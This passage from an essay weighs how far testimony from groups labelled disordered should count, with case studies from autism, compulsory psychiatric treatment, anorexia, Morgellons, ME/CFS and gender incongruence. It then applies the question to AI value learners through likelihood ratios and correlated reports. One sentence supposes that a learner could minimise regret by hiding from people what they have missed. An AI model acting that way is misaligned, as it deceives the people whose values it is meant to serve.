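Some psychologists have doubted that autistic people can describe their own traits accurately. Gernsbacher, Stevenson and Dern (2017), in *Specificity, contexts, and reference groups matter when assessing autistic traits*, made the items of a standard questionnaire more precise. For example, they changed "I like being around other people" to specify either autistic or non-autistic people, and 124 autistic and 124 non-autistic adults responded to both versions. On a scale from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning more difficulty, the autistic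 participants averaged 4.2 for dealing with non-autistic people and 3.2 for dealing with other autistic people. The non-autistic participants averaged 2.4 for dealing with other non-autistic people and 3.0 for dealing with autistic people.

Many questionnaires don't specify who the respondent is interacting with, and people then seem to make their own assumption. Autistic participants' scores on an ordinary autism questionnaire correlated at 0.52 with their answers about interacting with non-autistic people, but only at 0.25 with their answers about interacting with autistic people. A clinician who asks an autistic man whether he finds conversation hard is therefore probably learning how he gets on with non-autistic people.

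In a second experiment, 82 autistic people rated how much descriptions such as "I behave in ways that seem strange or bizarre" applied to them, from 0 to 3. Their ratings averaged 1.39 when they gave their own opinion, 1.63 when they said what non-autistic people would think, and 0.89 when they said what autistic people would think. Gernsbacher and colleagues conclude that autistic people are adept at reporting their own traits. The experiments do not establish this, because nobody compared the answers with how the participants behaved. Participants also rated each item from all three points of view in a row, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. And people counted as autistic only if they scored highly on another self-report questionnaire, which excluded anyone who did not notice their own traits.

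Gernsbacher and colleagues cite better evidence from studies that compared reports with an objective measure. Autistic people's reports came closer to the measure than their parents' reports. Parents underestimated their children's intelligence and overestimated their anxiety. In one study, parents' depression was a better predictor of how they rated their children's autistic traits than objective measures of those traits were. These findings come from people who could answer a questionnaire, so they may not apply to those who cannot. They are still a reason to check parents' reports about children who cannot speak for themselves, for instance by observing the child.

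An accurate report of an experience can also support a mistaken explanation of it. Autistic people may well find it tiring to talk to non-autistic people, as the 2017 answers suggest. But a conversation can be tiring without conveying less information, and in the larger of Crompton's two storytelling experiments, mixed groups passed on as much as the others.

### Looking back on compulsory treatment

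Doctors who override a refusal often expect the patient to be grateful later. Owen, David and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity*, using 350 consecutive admissions to a London psychiatric hospital. They assessed whether each patient had the capacity to make treatment decisions on arrival. A month later, they asked those who had lacked it whether someone else had needed to decide for them, and whether it had been the right kind of decision.

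Of the patients who had regained capacity, 83% approved (95% confidence interval 66% to 93%). The width of that interval implies that only about 35 people were in this group. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*, patients who had not regained capacity were less likely to approve. The difference could be due to clearer judgement or to the way assessors decide who has regained capacity.

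Approval was less common in studies that asked involuntary patients in general. Priebe, Onchev and colleagues interviewed 2,326 of them in 11 European countries and asked later whether the admission had been right. Depending on the country, 39% to 71% said yes after one month, and 46% to 86% after three months. Such wide differences suggest that approval depends partly on how hospitals treat people, not only on whether they recover, although patients may also have differed between countries in other ways.

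Priebe's earlier research in England covered 1,570 involuntary patients. The researchers interviewed half of them in the first week and about half of those again a year later. Of the patients interviewed a year later, 40% thought their admission had been justified, but they made up only about a quarter of the original group. If all the missing patients approved, the true share would be about 85%, and if none of them did, it would be about 10%. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether the missing patients were more or less likely to approve. Those who resented their treatment may have refused to be interviewed, while those who had recovered and gone back to work may have been hard to reach.

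Patients may also feel pressure to agree. A month after admission, some are still on the ward or depend on the doctors who detained them, and they may suspect that their doctors will treat criticism as a lack of insight. Researchers can promise confidentiality, but a patient who has learned to hide symptoms to go home may not believe that promise.

Even an honest patient can be wrong about whether treatment helped. A woman who says that her detention was necessary is partly saying that she would have done worse without it, which she cannot observe. Nor can a man observe whether he would have recovered at home. Both know what the ward and the drugs were like and how they feel now, but whether the treatment made the difference is a question about cause, and the dialysis patients answered a similar question incorrectly.

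### What would settle the rest

People report most reliably on present experience, such as pain, mood or whether a drug makes them drowsy. They do worse when they explain what caused an experience, predict how they will feel or judge a life they have not tried, and doctors have the same weakness. When a psychoanalyst in 1960 told a contented gay patient that he would be happier as a heterosexual, the analyst was guessing about a different life from the one the patient was describing. A doctor can make a better guess by following many patients over time, but the extra trust should then go to the records rather than the doctor's impression.

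Researchers could test whether former patients misremember life with a colostomy by following people through a reversal. Before the operation, they would sample each person's mood and life satisfaction and ask the person to predict both for afterwards. A year later, they would measure both again and ask the person to recall the earlier period. If the recollections were much worse than the original ratings, former patients would be misremembering. If they matched, former patients would deserve more trust than Smith and colleagues give them.

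Compulsory treatment is harder to study, because nobody could ethically detain people at random. But patients often see whichever doctor is on duty, and some doctors detain people more readily than others. Researchers could compare the patients of doctors who detain many people with those of doctors who detain few. Several years later, once nobody had power over the patients, interviewers with no connection to the hospital would ask them about their mood, life satisfaction and views of the treatment.

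If patients of doctors who detain more readily reported doing better than other doctors' patients, that would support the doctors' prediction that patients will be grateful. If they reported doing no better, grateful patients would probably be crediting detention with a recovery that would have happened anyway. The comparison would work only if the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, for example in the drugs they prescribed. It would also apply only to borderline cases, since almost any doctor would detain the most severely ill patients.

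## Would deference also have accepted claims that were wrong?

People who want testimony to count for more usually cite groups whose objections succeeded, such as the gay activists of 1973. These cases are a biased sample, since historians write books about reversals and few people remember campaigns that failed because their claims were false. A rule of believing groups labelled disordered or irrational would look reliable if we checked it only against the successes, however many mistakes it led to in other cases.

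This selection effect hides half of what we need to know. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. When the evidence is a group's objection to a verdict:

likelihood ratio = P(objection | verdict wrong) / P(objection | verdict right)

Suppose that one verdict in five is wrong, and that 90% of wrongly labelled groups object, compared with 60% of rightly labelled groups. Wrongly labelled groups are then 1.5 times as likely to object, and an objection raises the probability that the verdict is wrong only from 20% to about 27%. Reversals help us estimate how often wrongly labelled groups object. Estimating how often rightly labelled groups object requires cases in which a group objected to a correct verdict, and nobody has a complete list of those.

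The bias can also run the other way. Until someone reverses a wrong verdict, the group's objection to it looks like a failure. For example, a list of failed objections drawn up in 1965 would have included Frank Kameny's.

### Anorexia as a way of life

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which people starve themselves, sometimes to death. On "pro-ana" websites, some of them promote it as a lifestyle choice. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* describes members swapping photographs and tips for extreme weight loss, and pairing up with "buddies" to help each other keep going. If endorsing a condition were enough to show that it isn't a disorder, doctors would have to treat self-starvation as a preference.

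Some of what people with anorexia say about how others treat them deserves belief. One, quoted in *Loneliness and Absence in Psychopathology*, recalled that "everyone was telling me what was wrong with me and how I should feel". According to *‘You Are Not Alone, We’ve Got You’*, some feminists have defended the websites as places where members can resist stigma. But a doctor who condescends to a patient can still be right that she is ill.

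The members' own posts count against the claim that they have just chosen a way of life. *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* summarises a 2016 study by Elad Yom-Tov and colleagues, who analysed 57,911 posts from the main pro-ana discussion board. The board's members seemed depressed, reported high rates of self-harm and suicide attempts, and were more interested in treatment than users of the other sites in the study. Their interest in treatment suggests that many were unhappy with how they were living.

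Starvation also changes how people think. When researchers in Minnesota underfed healthy volunteers for six months in the 1940s, many of the men became depressed and preoccupied with food. An underweight person's endorsement may therefore result partly from being underweight. Doctors can test this by asking her again after she has gained weight.

People who are recovering tend to describe the illness differently. *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery* examined posts on Twitter and Tumblr. One woman wrote that she now had a healthy body and was happy when friends said she looked better, but was nervous about going swimming with them. Another was proud of having gained weight, although part of her was sad about it. Both women seem to have kept wanting to be thin after they stopped endorsing that wish.

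This evidence favours the doctors, but it is weak. It excludes people who have died of anorexia, and people who regret recovering are unlikely to post encouragement to others. Someone who recovers may also adopt her clinic's account of what was wrong with her. Researchers would learn more by questioning the same patients before, during and after treatment, including those who drop out.

If moderators on these websites remove dissent, a thousand members who call anorexia a choice provide little more evidence than a few would. *ProAna Worlds*, which studies the communities as echo chambers, notes that the older sites were heavily moderated and often required a password. A group that excludes dissent also can't supply the critical reflection that standpoint theorists ask for.

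### Morgellons

In 2002 Mary Leitao, an American with a degree in biology, revived the old name "Morgellons" for a condition she believed her young son had, in which fibres came out of skin sores. Other people recognised their own symptoms in descriptions on the internet. Many dermatologists thought they had delusional infestation, the false belief that parasites or other things are living in the skin. Leitao and several doctors tried to distinguish the two conditions in a study of 25 patients, *Morgellons disease, illuminating an undefined illness* (Harvey, Bransfield and colleagues, 2009), but they acknowledged that the label of delusion fitted most of the patients.

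The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated an unexplained skin condition in *Clinical, Epidemiologic, Histopathologic and Molecular Features of an Unexplained Dermopathy* (Pearson, Selby and colleagues, 2012). The researchers found 115 members of a Californian health plan who reported fibres, specks or other material coming out of their skin, along with sores or disturbing sensations. They took people's word for these symptoms when deciding whom to include, then examined 41 of the 115 and took skin samples from 31.

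Sixteen of the 37 samples from sores contained foreign material, mostly cellulose that looked like cotton. It nearly always lay in the scab, on the surface or at the edge of the sample. Five of 22 samples from normal skin also had cotton-like fibres beside them or at the edge. We would expect this if lint from clothes settles everywhere and sticks best to sores. Fifteen of the samples from sores showed signs of scratching or long-term irritation. The researchers found no parasites. Some people had suggested Lyme disease as the cause, but nobody tested positive for it on the confirmatory blood test.

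The patients were right that they were unwell. About 54% of those who answered the survey rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 17.5% of Californians. Laboratory tests also confirmed common bacteria in six skin samples, probably because sores had become infected. Antibiotics can treat such infections, which a doctor would have missed by dismissing everything these patients said. But accepting their explanation might have led to years of treatment for parasites that nobody could find.

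Pearson and colleagues left open whether Morgellons was a new condition or a known one such as delusional infestation. Their study had no comparison group. Half of the 40 patients who gave hair samples had traces of drugs, including prescribed ones. Some drugs can cause crawling sensations, but patients may also have taken drugs to relieve their symptoms.

Doctors still disagree somewhat about how to classify Morgellons. *Insights into the Medical Evaluation of Ekbom Syndrome* classes it as delusional infestation, partly because patients' symptoms have cleared up with antipsychotics. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some drugs chemically related to antipsychotics also relieve itching. *Treatment of Morgellons disease with doxycycline* describes opinion as split over whether the condition is a skin disease or a delusion, and notes that the antipsychotic trials were small. The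 claim that the body produces the fibres has held up much less well than the claim that something is wrong with the skin.

### B4U-ACT and harm to others

B4U-ACT is an American organisation in which people sexually attracted to children work with mental-health professionals to make therapy easier to get. *The Ethical Boundaries of Patient and Advocate Influence on DSM-5* discusses its campaign against expanding the diagnosis of paedophilia, which early drafts of the DSM-5 would have extended to attraction to children in the first years of puberty. The group complained, among other things, that researchers had mainly studied convicted offenders. Gay activists had made a similar complaint about samples of patients and prisoners, and it is fair here too, because a study of offenders cannot show how many people with the attraction never offend, or what helps them not to.

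The APA kept the diagnosis but dropped the expansion, which several forensic psychologists and psychiatrists had also opposed. Under Robert Spitzer's 1973 test of distress or impairment, a man who abuses children, feels no distress and holds down a job might have no disorder. The APA came close to this mistake in 1994, when the DSM's fourth edition required distress or impairment for a diagnosis of paedophilia. Its 2000 revision allowed the diagnosis without either if the person had acted on the urges.

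Such a man may be sincere when he says he is content, but that has no bearing on whether he harms a child, who cannot consent and whose own account is also testimony. The World Health Organization (WHO) made a similar distinction in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which kept paedophilic disorder but dropped categories such as fetishistic transvestism. According to *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses*, the WHO dropped those categories because they involve solitary or consensual activity and no inherent harm.

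People who have the attraction and never act on it can still tell clinicians things nobody else knows, such as what stopped them from asking for help earlier. Listening to them about this could protect children, and it does not require accepting their views on the diagnosis.

### ME/CFS and the PACE trial

People with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME/CFS), have long said that exertion makes them worse, sometimes for days. PACE, a British trial with 641 patients, tested two treatments based on a different theory. According to this theory, patients stayed ill because they had lost fitness through inactivity and had come to fear activity after mistaking the normal effects of exertion for signs of disease, not because they had a continuing disease. In graded exercise therapy, patients gradually increased their activity. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT),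 they also worked on their beliefs about the illness.

Critics on Twitter, quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, were not quite fair to accuse the trial of "completely ignoring the patient voice". *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* explains that the researchers added a third treatment, pacing, because surveys by the charity Action for ME had found that its members considered pacing the most helpful approach. The charity's chief executive also sat on the committee that managed the trial.

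In 2011 and 2013 the researchers reported that CBT and graded exercise helped, and that 22% of the patients given each treatment recovered. Patients suspected that the definition of recovery was too generous. One of them, Alem Matthees, obtained the data under freedom-of-information law. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, a team that included Matthees and other patients, then applied the definitions the researchers had published in 2007, before they had any results (*Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, 2018).

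| Outcome after one year | CBT | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as reported in 2011 | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the 2007 definition | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as reported in 2013 | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, by the 2007 definition | 7% | 4% | 3% |

Each group had about 160 people, so by the original definition about eleven recovered with CBT and about five with medical care alone. The later definition lowered the required score for physical function from 85 out of 100 to 60. Patients needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so someone could enter at 65, fall to 60 and still meet that part of the definition. They would also have had to say their health was much better overall, but this is still an odd way to measure recovery.

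Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, defended the trial, in which all three had taken part. They replied that the independent committees overseeing it had approved the changes to the main outcomes before anyone analysed the data. They preferred the later recovery rates because these matched other research and their clinical experience, and added that CBT and graded exercise came out ahead under every definition. The committees' approval is a good answer to the charge that the researchers changed the main outcomes after seeing the results, but it does not show that a score of 60 means recovery. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, say the disagreement arises partly because they consider a trial's protocol a contract, while the researchers consider it a preliminary plan.

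The two sides also disagree about whether the smaller improvements could be due to chance. For improvement by the 2007 definition, the p-values were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for graded exercise. A researcher who makes several comparisons usually divides the standard threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Wilshire and colleagues count the six in the protocol, which lowers the threshold to 0.008, and neither p-value is below it. Sharpe and colleagues think the right number is two, which makes the threshold 0.025, and both p-values are below that. Either way, about ten more patients in every hundred reported improvement with each treatment than with medical care alone.

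It is less clear that they were healthier. They knew which treatment they were getting, and the CBT manual told them it was "a powerful and safe treatment". Sharpe and colleagues point out that patients had found pacing just as credible beforehand, yet it did worst. That is a good argument against an effect of initial expectations, but a weaker one against encouragement during treatment. Wilshire and colleagues found no advantage in fitness, days lost from work or benefit claims. The graded exercise group walked about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the group given medical care alone, although many patients skipped the test. After two years or more, the groups' ratings of fatigue and physical function no longer differed, but many patients had received other treatments by then, which makes that result hard to interpret.

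In 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service, reversed its earlier advice. According to Pulse, it told doctors not to offer exercise programmes with "fixed incremental increases", and to explain that CBT may help with symptoms but is not a cure. A NICE director said it had listened to patients' "real, lived experience and testimony" as well as the scientific evidence. Three clinicians resigned from the committee in protest, according to *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*.

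Supporters of the two treatments later accused NICE of mishandling the evidence in eight ways. Barry, who had chaired the guideline committee, defended the guideline with Kelley and other colleagues in a 2024 reply, *NICE guideline on ME/CFS*. According to extracts posted on a patients' forum (SNT Gatchaman, 2024), the committee weighed limited, short-term benefits against considerable evidence of harm, which Barry and colleagues concede was of low quality. In one study, up to 74% of patients said graded exercise had harmed them.

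That figure may be too high, since people are more likely to answer a survey about a treatment that hurt them. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that therapists outside trials may also have pushed patients too fast. But there was a warning in the trial itself, where 8% of the graded exercise group had a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, compared with 4% of those given medical care alone. The two sides also disagree about what the treatment was. Its supporters say that patients and therapists negotiated each step, while *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* argues from the trial's manual that the increases were fixed.

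Deferring to patients could not have settled this dispute, because both sides relied on what patients said. Participants in the trial reported feeling better after CBT and graded exercise, while survey respondents reported that exercise had made them worse. Someone had to judge which reports were more reliable and whether both could be true of different patients.

Little evidence supports the patients' own remedy. Patients in the trial's pacing group did no better than those given medical care alone, although their pacing was a new therapy that the researchers had designed for the trial. Barry and colleagues admit that evidence is lacking for energy management, which NICE now recommends. They defend it because, unlike with graded exercise, they see no sign that it does harm.

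The evidence since then has been mixed. *Toward a Molecular Reclassification of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* describes a study of 15,579 patients that linked eight regions of the genome to the condition, several of them near genes involved in immunity or the nervous system. This makes it harder to believe that lost fitness and fear explain everything, but it does not rule out that they play a part, and it is not direct evidence about exercise. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, announced in *Update on ‘Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome’* that it would not update its review of exercise after all, citing too little new research and a lack of resources.

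Writing for a patients' charity in *MEA Research*, Reid (2026) reported that low-dose naltrexone had worked no better than a placebo in a Canadian trial on ME/CFS after Covid. Some patients had been taking the drug and recommending it to others. Patients who are right that doctors misunderstood their illness can still be wrong about what relieves it.

### Gender incongruence in ICD-11

Transgender campaigners won part of what they wanted from the WHO. The previous edition of its classification listed "transsexualism" as a mental disorder. ICD-11, which the WHO adopted in 2019, replaced it with "gender incongruence", a marked and lasting mismatch between a person's experienced gender and the sex assigned at birth, and moved the diagnosis to a chapter on sexual health. The WHO kept a diagnosis because transgender people often need one to get hormones or surgery.

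The case for the move is that being transgender need not cause distress, and much of it comes from other people. *Gender Identity* argues that the suffering results from society's failure to accept bodily diversity. The WHO's main evidence came from field studies. In Mexico City, Rebeca Robles and colleagues interviewed 250 transgender adults about their adolescence. Most remembered distress, but social rejection and violence predicted it better than the features of incongruence did. Researchers in several other countries ran similar studies.

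These studies support the first half of the case better than the second. Some participants reported no distress, so incongruence does not always bring it. But the studies interviewed only transgender people, and without a comparison group they cannot measure how much distress incongruence itself causes. Participants also had to recall events from years earlier. *What is a mental disorder?* cites a high risk of suicide and preliminary evidence of brain differences as reasons to keep a psychiatric diagnosis, but it also acknowledges the argument that stigma causes the distress. A difference in the brain would not make something a disorder, though, and stigma can also raise the risk of suicide. The DSM-5 keeps a diagnosis of "gender dysphoria", based on distress or impairment, so the two main manuals now disagree.

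Transgender people disagreed about the WHO's proposals. *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood* reports on a survey of 628 people in the Netherlands, Belgium and Britain, most of them transgender people or their partners and relatives. Most liked the new name and few wanted the diagnosis for adults and adolescents removed, but they were less keen on the diagnosis for children before puberty. According to *Gender Incongruence of Childhood*, 42.9% of the transgender respondents thought that if the childhood diagnosis left the mental-health chapter, it should leave the classification altogether, while 33.6% wanted to keep it. The WHO kept it, contrary to the view of the largest group.

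Whether doctors should give minors puberty blockers or hormones is a separate dispute. In England the Cass Review concluded in 2024 that the evidence for these treatments was weak, and the government has since banned new prescriptions of blockers for this purpose to under-18s outside research. In 2023 the American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for access to them. Supporters argue that puberty causes changes that are hard to undo, so waiting can also do harm, and that many young people report relief. Critics worry about effects on bone and fertility, and that some patients may later regret treatment.

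The WHO's choice of chapter for gender incongruence does not settle this. Pregnancy isn't a mental disorder either, and doctors still need evidence about the drugs they give to pregnant women. A 14-year-old is the best witness to how distressed she is now, but neither she nor her doctor can predict with much confidence whether she will want children at 30.

### What separates the claims that held up

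The claims that held up mostly harmed nobody else, agreed with outside tests and concerned experience more than its causes. We might also expect people who no longer have a condition to still endorse what they said while they had it. These four features are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are easy to find once we know which claims held up. Four yes-or-no features give 16 combinations, more than the number of cases here, so some pattern was bound to fit.

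Independent tests are the best way to distinguish the correct claims from the wrong ones. Evelyn Hooker's judges could not tell gay men's inkblot records from heterosexual men's, and analysing the PACE trial data with the original definition of recovery supported the ME/CFS patients' suspicions. In the Morgellons case, the CDC looked for a source of fibres inside the skin and did not find one. But what the evidence appears to show can depend on when someone looks and who holds the data. In 1955 a psychiatrist could have said that research supported calling homosexuality a disorder, and in 2013 the PACE results seemed to refute the patients. Laboratory tests also cannot show whether a trait is a disorder, to the extent that this is a question of value.

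The distinction between experience and cause works well for Morgellons, where the itching was real and the explanation was probably wrong, but less well for ME/CFS. "Exercise makes me worse" is a claim about cause, yet a patient who collapses after each outing and feels better after rest has some evidence for it. "I choose to starve" sounds like a report of experience but also claims that the wish does not come from illness. It may be more useful to ask whether the speaker would have noticed being wrong. Someone with ME/CFS could find out by having a good week after a long walk. Someone with Morgellons who sees a fibre in a sore cannot tell by looking whether it came from her body or her shirt.

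Asking people who have left a condition would have given the wrong answer about homosexuality. In 2003 Spitzer published interviews with 200 people who said therapy had made them more heterosexual, and most were pleased with the result. In 2012 he apologised, because he had no way of knowing whether their accounts were true. The participants had volunteered to show that change was possible, often encouraged by religious groups or therapists. The method also misses people whose condition never ends. It is more trustworthy when researchers follow everyone who had the condition and nobody rewards a particular answer.

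The harm to children is enough to reject any defense of abusing them, but people also allege harm without evidence. In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant campaigned against a gay-rights law in Florida under the name "Save Our Children", although there was no good evidence that gay teachers endangered anyone. Pro-ana websites are a harder case. Studies have found that visitors have more eating disorders, but people who are already ill are also more likely to seek the websites out. If the websites do make visitors ill, that would be a reason to restrict them even if some members were right about their own lives.

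## How far should endorsement move a value learner?

Speech is behaviour too, so under the impossibility result, treating an endorsement as evidence of what someone values is a normative assumption. A designer has to decide which assumption about speech to build in and how much weight to give it.

### Regret

Armstrong's first candidate is regret. The learner would assume that people who say they are unhappy with how something turned out usually mean it. Suppose someone has an even chance of getting a sword or an iPhone as a gift. They say they are happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the phone. In a slightly simplified version of Armstrong's model, three numbers describe what this person wants:

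- a is the extra reward from getting the sword instead of the phone.
- s is the extra reward from saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after getting the sword.
- t is the extra reward from saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after getting the phone.

| Planner | Values that fit the behaviour | Values left after assuming that regret is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | s > 0, t < 0, any a | s > 0, t < 0, a > 0 |
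| Fully anti-rational | s < 0, t > 0, any a | s < 0, t > 0, a > 0 |

Chance decides the gift, so we can't infer anything about *a* from the behaviour alone. The regret assumption establishes that the person wanted the sword, but not whether they are rational. On the anti-rational reading, they want the sword and want to lie about it, but botch the lie.

Further observation now helps if the person can influence which gift arrives. They look rational if they work to get the sword and then say they wanted it, and anti-rational if they avoid the sword and then say the same. A planner could still be rational about swords and anti-rational about speech, but describing it takes a longer program, so a learner that favors simple explanations can set that possibility aside.

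The trouble is that regret is not always sincere. The person may be thanking a beloved but formal relative who chose the present. Once the learner needs a complicated rule for when to believe people, the simple explanation loses its advantage. Armstrong suggests asking people when regret is likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of it in the brain and body. Armstrong also warns that a learner needs other assumptions to balance this one, or it will simply minimise regret. (It could do that by hiding from people what they have missed.)

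Sincere regret can also mislead a value learner. Many of the gay men who saw psychoanalysts in 1960 sincerely wished they were heterosexual, and a learner that took their regret at face value would have accepted the diagnosis. But some of them may have regretted only how other people treated them.

### Stated values

Armstrong also considers using everything people say about their values. People lie, mislead and contradict themselves, so engineers might train the learner on labelled examples of lies and half-truths. But the labels also have to come from people. Speakers who label their own statements have the same blind spots as before, and if other people do the labelling, the learner uses one group's biases to assess another's. If a patient says "I don't need this drug" and a psychiatrist labels the sentence as denial, the learner is trained as if the psychiatrist were right, which is the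 point in dispute.

Programmers may introduce normative assumptions without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, point out that programmers can do this just by correcting errors that look obvious.

Armstrong's alternative starts from how people distinguish biases from values, which they do largely by judging what ought not to matter. Suppose a shopper offers more for a product after hearing a high random number. In a second case, the shopper offers more after the seller compliments them than after the seller insults them. In a third, the seller delivers the compliment or insult in front of a worldwide audience. Armstrong would call the first response a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second in between. On this account, people rely on stories about themselves in which a few deep emotions count, and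 they treat small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions. Armstrong would first train a system to recognise the main emotions and stories, and only then let it learn from what people say.

Armstrong concedes that the proposal is vague and that different cultures would draw the lines differently. This is the main difficulty for labelled groups. An autistic woman may take the same route to work every day and be upset all morning if she can't. Most people would call that a compulsion, but she may think the routine is one of the things that make her life good. A learner that began with most people's stories would assign her routine to the planner p before she had said anything about it.

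### Consensus as a definition or as evidence

A designer can use agreement among observers in two ways. One is to make it the definition of a mistake, so that a choice is a mistake exactly when suitable observers agree that it is. Testimony from the person who made the choice then matters only if it changes the observers' minds. If the observers are the APA's trustees, same-sex desire was a malfunction on 14 December 1973 and stopped being one the next day. A learner built this way could record the change, but it couldn't represent the earlier verdict as wrong.

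The other way is to treat agreement as evidence. The designer assumes that a choice is the person's own if it meets some other condition, for example that they would stand by it if they were well informed, were under no pressure and had time to think. Observers' agreement and the person's endorsement are then both evidence about whether the choice meets that condition, and either can be wrong.

This second design still contains a definition, because a learner can't do without a normative assumption. Its advantage is that nobody's present opinion settles the answer. But nobody can observe what a person would think under ideal conditions, so the accuracy of the learner's estimates may never be known. Researchers could partly check the estimates by following people whose circumstances improve, such as patients who leave hospital, and seeing whether the experts' or the patients' earlier judgements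 better predicted what the patients later endorsed.

A cautious designer might still prefer the definition, because a machine that treats all human agreement as fallible could end up with a bizarre theory of what people want, and the definition would prevent that. But restricting what the machine may do with its theory would also reduce the danger, without making today's verdicts permanent.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people have a fixed set of preferences for a machine to discover. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. They would have everyone with a stake negotiate the standards of a good assistant, and have the assistant follow them. If agreement required every group's consent, a labelled group could refuse a standard that treated its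 members' choices as errors. But if a majority were enough, a consensus of more voters would again define what a mistake is.

### The weight of one endorsement

Suppose consensus is evidence, and it leaves the learner 80% sure that a person's choice is a mistake. The person then endorses the choice.

The learner can weigh the endorsement as it would a group's objection to a verdict, by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio. It starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, that the choice expresses the person's values. If 90% of people who truly value such a choice would endorse it, and 60% of mistaken people would too, the ratio is 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375, which raises the probability from 20% to 27%.

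| Would endorse it if they value it | Would endorse it if mistaken | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it expresses their values, if they endorse it | The same chance, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% | 3% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% | Never happens |

In the last row, everyone denies being mistaken, whether they are or not, so the denial tells the learner nothing.

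The final column is a check on bad reasoning. In the first row, the learner assigns a 66% probability to an endorsement. Its confidence in the person would rise to 27% with an endorsement and fall to 6% without one. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 20%, its starting level. If an endorsement would raise the learner's confidence, the lack of one must lower it. A psychiatrist who counts both agreement and disagreement as signs of illness breaks this rule.

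The numbers are illustrative, and the share of mistaken people who would endorse their choice matters a great deal. Machine-learning researchers often model human error in a way that would set this share much too low. They usually use Boltzmann rationality, which Tan and colleagues criticise. This model makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c), where a higher β means fewer slips. Researchers have extended the model to things people say.

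Suppose a learner uses this model for a yes-or-no question and assumes that an honest answer is worth the same to everyone. If people who value the choice endorse it 90% of the time, the model implies that people who don't value it endorse it 10% of the time. An endorsement is then nine times as likely from someone who values the choice, so a single one raises the learner's estimate that the person values it from 20% to 69%. The model allows for random slips but not for someone who is sincerely and consistently mistaken, which is usually the claim behind a verdict of disorder.

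The rate also depends on when people are asked. If starvation keeps a woman with anorexia endorsing her diet, fewer such patients should endorse it once they have regained weight. If the rate among mistaken people fell from 60% to 20%, an endorsement at that point would be evidence three times as strong.

But circumstances can also discourage people from standing by choices they do value. Suppose a clinic discharges patients sooner if they renounce their old way of life. Perhaps only 30% of patients who value that life would now say so, against 20% of those who were mistaken, which brings the ratio back to 1.5. Renouncing it is also weak evidence, since 70% of the first group and 80% of the second do so. It lowers the learner's probability that a patient values the old life only from 20% to 18%.

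### Many people who agree

If ten members of a labelled group endorsed the same kind of choice and the learner treated their reports as independent, it would multiply its odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. Its estimate of the probability that the choice expresses their values would rise from 20% to 94%. That estimate would be far too high if all ten had learned from the same internet forum how to describe their lives.

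A standard result in statistics shows how much to discount them. Suppose each report has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The average of n reports then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent reports has a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent reports that the n correlated ones are worth:

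m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so any number of such reports is worth at most two independent ones. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for yes-or-no endorsements. Applied to these endorsements, it implies that the ten raise the estimate to about 34% and that a million would raise it to about 36%.

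The correlation between people's errors is what matters. Ten people may agree because they are all correct, so agreement alone doesn't show that they influenced one another. Researchers could estimate the correlation by asking members of a group questions with known answers and checking whether they make the same mistakes. They could also compare people who have the condition but have never met.

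Experts who trained together need the same discount. Suppose the learner starts at even odds and, after hearing from ten psychiatrists it treats as independent, becomes 80% confident that a choice does not express the person's values. If the psychiatrists' errors also have a correlation of 0.5, its confidence should be only 56%. The chance that the choice does express the person's values is then 44% rather than 20%, before anyone asks the person. One endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise that chance to 54%. In this example, correcting for the experts' shared training changes the estimate more than twice as much as the endorsement does.

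American psychiatrists in the 1960s, many of them trained in the same psychoanalytic theory, fit this description well. Adding ninety more psychiatrists like the first ten would have raised the number of independent opinions from 1.8 to just under 2. Adding one witness whose errors were unrelated to theirs would have raised it by 1. A learner should therefore look for people from different backgrounds, such as autistic adults who have never joined an organisation or doctors who trained in another tradition.

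People's reports become less independent when they compare experiences, which is a problem for Judi Chamberlin's patient groups and for standpoint theory. A learner could ask people before and after they join a group. If the group produces a new idea, such as that a drug causes the flatness that doctors blame on illness, the learner should treat the idea as one hypothesis to test, however many members repeat it.

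### Acting while unsure

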